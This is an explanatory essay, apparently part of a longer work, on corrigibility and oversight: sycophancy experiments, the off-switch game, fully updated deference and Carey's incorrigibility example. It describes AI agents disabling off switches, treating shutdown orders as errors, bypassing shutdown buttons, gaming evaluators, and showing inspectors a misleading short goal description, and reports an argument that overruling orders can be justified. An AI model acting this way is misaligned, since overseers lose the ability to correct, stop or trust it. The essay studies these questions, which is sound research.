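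Harris and colleagues tested a way to separate the task from the evaluator's faults. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator. When people later use the model, they tell it that the evaluator is good. In one experiment, a model had to check a user's answer to a simple addition problem. The reward for correctly rejecting a wrong answer was always 1, while the reward for agreeing with it ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

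If every value of s in that range is equally likely, wrongly agreeing also earns 1 on average. A model without access to s therefore gets the same average reward for always agreeing as for doing the sum correctly, and always agreeing takes less computation. If the prompt describes how suggestible the evaluator is, the model can learn to agree only when s is above 1. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

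| Training | Accuracy | Rate of wrongly agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 73.8% | 21.6% |

In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond strongly to them, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic. The averages don't show this difference. The model was already sycophantic before this training, so the experiment doesn't show that training simplified its goal.

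In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. An automated grader rated 64.8 per cent of the answers even-handed, compared with about 50 per cent for models trained without correct labels. But the original model scored 82.0 per cent, so the labels only limited the damage from the slanted articles. The method also requires designers to know how their feedback is faulty. For example, designers who didn't realise that privacy mattered couldn't label their ratings "ignores privacy".

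Designers can also use AI systems to help people judge, an approach called scalable oversight. By the earlier table, help that raised a patient's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent would reduce the number of cases she has to judge from 85 to 20. But this help would do little good if the AI overlooked the same things she did.

### Why would an agent let itself be switched off?

People who can't judge everything an agent does may at least want to be able to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to let people stop it. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It can act without permission, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the act and let the human choose whether to switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

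Suppose the care assistant is thinking about putting a camera in every room. This is worth 3 if the patient doesn't mind, which has a probability of 0.6, and −2 if she does. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0. If the assistant lets her decide and she never makes a mistake, she will allow the cameras only when they are good for her, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

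0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.8 − 2.6e.

This is more than 1.0 as long as e is below about 31 per cent. The assistant defers because it can learn something about what she wants from her decision, not because it has any built-in respect for her authority.

Deference becomes harder to justify as the assistant grows more confident.

| Probability that the cameras are good for her | Value of acting alone | Largest error rate at which deferring pays |
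|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 3 | None |

An agent that is certain of one goal never gains by deferring to a human, and it loses by deferring if the human might make a mistake. This is a problem for people supervising a more capable agent, because the agent may become confident about cases in which they are still likely to make mistakes.

People may make fewer errors when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the human less likely to choose wrongly when the difference in value is large. They also accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car's task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and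 any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The game gives an agent another reason not to simplify its goal. Suppose the patient errs 10 per cent of the time. With privacy in its goal, the assistant expects 1.54 from deferring to her and 1.0 from installing the cameras without asking, so it lets her decide. If it deleted privacy, it would be certain that the cameras were worth 3 and would expect only 2.7 from deferring, so it would install them without asking. Measured by its original goal, that choice would lose 0.54 in expectation, and an assistant that foresaw this would count the loss against deleting privacy.

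Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is more willing to defer but produces less value. The loss is greater when the agent has many possible actions, because it has trouble deciding which one to propose.

### When the agent has nothing left to ask

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its proposed action only from the human's decision about whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

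Suppose the assistant could read the patient's old letters and learn with 95 per cent accuracy whether she would mind the cameras. If reading them reduces the plan's value by 0.1, the plan is worth 1.8 − 2.6 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 1.57, slightly more than the 1.54 from letting her decide. If the letters suggest that she wouldn't mind, the assistant becomes about 97 per cent confident of this. It would then let her stop it only if she made mistakes less than about 2 per cent of the time.

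Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers in order to learn has no reason to keep deferring once it expects to learn nothing more from its principal. It may still be unsure what she wants, but it will act on its best estimate and treat her attempts to stop it as an obstacle.

One reply is that such an agent is right to resist. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants and acts on its best estimate. If the second robot's model of the human is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better unless she always gives the best possible order. As it learns more about what she wants, it follows fewer of her orders, until it follows only those that are the best choice. A patient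 who wanted good results from a reliable assistant would have no reason to object to this.

But if the patient isn't sure that the assistant's model is correct, relying on it risks losing much more than it could gain. In the example, the assistant gains only 0.03 by relying on the letters if they are 95 per cent accurate. If they were really 70 per cent accurate, the plan would be worth 0.92, which is 0.62 less than letting her decide. She would therefore want to keep the off switch unless she was at least 95 per cent sure that the assistant was right about the letters.

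*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this kind of error is disastrous. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a safe act is worth 1. A risky act is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and the human knows which case she is in. In 10 per cent of systems, a programmer's sign error makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty system therefore always takes the risky act, whatever the human recommends, and in 5 per cent of all cases the result is −50. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

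Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system can decide whether to obey it. The faulty system is still uncertain about what the human wants, but every possibility it considers contains the same mistake. When she tells it to shut down, it concludes that she has made an error.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether an agent's willingness to overrule people is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. They disagree less about the mathematics than about how far designers can trust an agent's model. A more reassuring theorem in *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should, provided four strict conditions hold. Among other things, the agent must know everything the human has observed, and the human must never ask it to shut down unnecessarily.

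### A smaller list of values makes an agent less obedient

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list of features a human might care about. The human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots that considered fewer features obeyed her less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still learned to do as well as possible.

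An agent that has simplified its account of what people might want is more likely to ignore the feedback that would correct it. For example, a patient who asks her assistant to take down a camera gives up a little safety. If the assistant's account leaves out privacy, it can't explain why she would do that, so the request looks like a mistake and the assistant has a reason to leave the camera up.

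Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect missing features. Their robot looks for the preferences that would make the human's orders most likely. After a single order, it should nearly always find preferences under which that order was the best choice. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it could have explained each one individually. If it often couldn't, it assumes that a feature is missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. But it works only if the missing value affects the early orders, and a patient who lives alone may not give an order that involves privacy for years.

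Carey doubts that designers could avoid the problem by making an agent uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, because reasoning about all possible values takes far too much computation. Designers will have to use shortcuts, and the off switch should still work if a shortcut leaves something out. The need to save computation can therefore undermine deference even if the agent would never choose to delete a value it had learned.

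### In favour of simple goals

If overseers have limited time and ability, they may do better with a simple goal they can check than with a complicated one they can't. Suppose a goal has 1,000 clauses and they get each one right 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that they get the whole goal right is about 37 per cent. With ten clauses, it is 99 per cent.

A goal can also be easier to inspect than the behaviour it produces. Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from Yudkowsky, who describes being driven to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that he will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. They expect this difference to grow, because agents will become more complicated much faster than human objectives do.

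Their own work shows how such an inspection might go. In the game where an agent had to cover a goal block, they measured how much each pixel affected the learned reward. The reward depended mainly on the picture after a move, although the true rule also needed the picture from before it. This made them suspect that the function depended only on whether a block was visible. They tested this with pictures that would never occur in the game, and when they filled the grid with goal blocks, the function gave a large negative reward. But these methods sometimes flag differences that don't affect what an agent does, and the researchers already knew the true rule. An inspector who didn't know that privacy mattered would have trouble noticing that a learned reward function left it out.

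Limited oversight could also give an agent an incentive to simplify its goal. Suppose a hospital will use the care assistant only if inspectors can verify its goal. Judged by the assistant's current goal, its care would be worth 100 if it kept that goal and 70 if it switched to a shorter one. If inspectors would verify the full goal with probability 0.4 and the shorter one with probability 0.9, keeping the full goal has an expected value of 40 and switching has an expected value of 63. The assistant has an incentive to actually replace its goal because the inspectors examine the goal itself. If they saw only a description of it, the assistant would do even better by keeping the full goal and showing them a short description.

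More capable inspectors would remove the incentive to simplify. If they approved the full goal 70 per cent of the time, keeping it would be worth 70, more than 63. Overseers who insist on simple goals may therefore get them, but they could lose part of what they care about.

### Could obedience be the whole goal?

Designers could instead give the agent a simple goal from the start, such as corrigibility, and leave the complicated values to people. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Paul Christiano argues that an agent that wanted to be corrigible would help people find and fix its remaining faults, so designers wouldn't have to get everything right at first. Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal.

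An agent that defers only to learn will stop deferring once it has learned enough, which is the problem of fully updated deference. Valuing correctability would avoid this problem, because the agent would have a reason to stay correctable however much it knew. This resembles an agent working from a simplified goal while keeping the original, except that people keep the original and the agent has to consult them.

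Corrigibility may be hard to express as a simple goal, though. Carey lists four conditions for it from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. The agent should want to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it or to press it itself, and should build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

Simple ways of meeting one condition tend to violate another. If designers offer the agent a large reward for shutting down, it shuts itself down even when it is working properly. If the reward instead equals what the agent would have earned by continuing from the point where people can press the button, it may still avoid reaching that point. In Carey's example, it does so if avoiding that point brings even a slight gain, perhaps from using the button's hardware for something else.

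Forcing the agent to obey shutdown commands works better. In the game with the sign error, the human can tell the system to take the safe act and shut it down if it takes the risky one. The human then gets 1 from each working system and 0 from each faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Carey prefers safeguards like this, which depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of an entire model of human values. But a faulty system will bypass the shutdown button if it can find a way to, and the average then becomes negative again.

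Designers also cannot rely on ordinary reward to make an agent corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its model, an agent that shuts down earns no further reward, while some states that people consider catastrophic still earn a positive reward. The agent can also replace its reward with a constant more than twice as high as any reward it could normally earn.

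"Follow instructions as intended" may not be a short goal either. *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that it is more complex to implement than it seems, and that training won't necessarily find the solution that seems natural to people. "Do what the human wants" has the same problem, because an agent would have to determine what someone would like if she knew all the consequences, which seems more complicated than predicting whether she will like its answer. Training on her approval could therefore turn an agent meant to be corrigible into one that only keeps her satisfied.

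If the designers succeeded, obedience would limit what the agent could achieve. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that follows every order can't do better than the person giving the orders. They recommend that robots lean towards obedience for now, while designers' models of people are poor, and decide more for themselves later. An obedient assistant would take down the camera when its patient asked, even if it had never learned about privacy. But it would leave up a camera she didn't know about, unless it was built to tell her what she would need to know to object.
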